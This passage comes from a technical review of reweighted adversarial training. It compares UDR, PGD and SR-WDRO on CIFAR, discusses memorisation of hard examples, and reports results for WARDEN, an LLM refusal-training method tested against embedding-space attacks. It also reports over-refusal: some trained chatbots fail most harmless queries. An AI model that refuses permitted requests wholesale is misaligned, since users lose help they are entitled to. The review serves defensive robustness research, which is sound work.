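| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 29.37% → 21.87% | 28.35% → 21.15% | 29.35% → 22.07% | 28.95% → 23.09% |

Reweighting raises UDR's final accuracy by one to two points in all three rows, but it raises PGD training's in only one. It lowers peak accuracy in all six comparisons. Anyone who can stop training near the peak would do better with plain UDR or plain PGD training than with either reweighted method.

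When a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 is trained to the end, SR-WDRO improves robustness by more than the loss of clean accuracy explains. It reaches 44.06% under AutoAttack with 83.34% clean accuracy, while interpolating between PGD models trained at 8/255 and 10/255 gives about 42.5% at the same clean accuracy. A larger KL budget reduces overfitting further, but at $\gamma=0.2$ clean accuracy drops to 80.4%.

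Giving hard examples more weight may also be the wrong response to overfitting. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, tracked the 10,000 hardest and 10,000 easiest CIFAR-10 training images, ranked by how often models got them wrong during training. After the learning rate dropped, robust training accuracy on the hard images began to rise just as robust test accuracy began to fall, while accuracy on the easy images stayed flat. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model memorises the labels of hard images. Removing those images improved test robustness. Their method instead keeps the hard images so that the model can still learn from them, but softens their labels, with the hardest images softened most.

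The lower peaks under reweighting fit this account, but the smaller decline afterwards does not, because extra weight on hard images should speed up memorisation. Liu and colleagues weight images by their current loss, whereas Lee and colleagues rank them by errors over a whole training run, so the two methods may pick out different images.

### WARDEN: reweighting for language models

Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, apply reweighting to chatbots that should refuse harmful requests. Their method, WARDEN, uses no Wasserstein distance and no Wasserstein dual. It builds on existing methods called CAT, CAPO and MixAT, which perturb a prompt's embeddings, the vectors that represent its words inside the model. WARDEN leaves these attacks unchanged and replaces the average of the losses with

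$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\epsilon+(\lambda+\kappa)\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{L_i/(\lambda+\kappa)}\Big)\Big\}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ limits the KL divergence of the weights from uniform weights, $\lambda$ sets the penalty for reweighting, and the constant $\kappa>0$ keeps the calculation stable. One version learns $\lambda$ gradually during training, and the other solves for the best $\lambda$ on every batch.

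The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, averaged over four kinds of attack. The table also gives each model's score on 40 harmless queries, which falls if the model refuses too much.

| Model and base method | Treatment of $\lambda$ | Attack success | Harmless queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | solved per batch | 44.12% → 20.63% | 97.5% → 95% |
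| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | solved per batch | 22.62% → 12.13% | 97.5% → 47.5% |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | learned | 10.00% → 5.62% | 100% → 95% |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | learned | 6.25% → 0% | 100% → 65% |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | solved per batch | 6.25% → 4.50% | 100% → 100% |
| Llama-2-7B, CAPO | solved per batch | 0% → 0.125% | 85% → 97.5% |

The Mistral-7B result with CAPO is the strongest, because attack success halves and the model remains useful. On Zephyr-7B, much of the apparent safety may come from refusing everything, since the model fails more than half of the harmless queries. The tests used only 40 harmful requests, so each request shifts an attack's success rate by 2.5 percentage points. The models are also small and older, so the results may not carry over to current ones.

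Zhang and colleagues compared fixing, learning and solving for $\lambda$, a comparison that is missing for UDR. On Mistral-7B with CAPO, attack success was 53.6% with $\lambda$ fixed at 5, 36.9% when training learned $\lambda$ from that starting value, and 20.6% when it solved for $\lambda$ on every batch. The best $\lambda$ soon fell to much smaller values, so a smaller fixed value might have closed part of the gap. The fixed version also did worse than CAPO without any reweighting (44.12%), which is odd because a large $\lambda$ should bring the weights back towards equality. Either 5 is not large compared with these losses, or results vary considerably between runs. Because this $\lambda$ penalizes changes in the weights rather than movement, the comparison doesn't show whether UDR gains anything by learning its penalty on movement.
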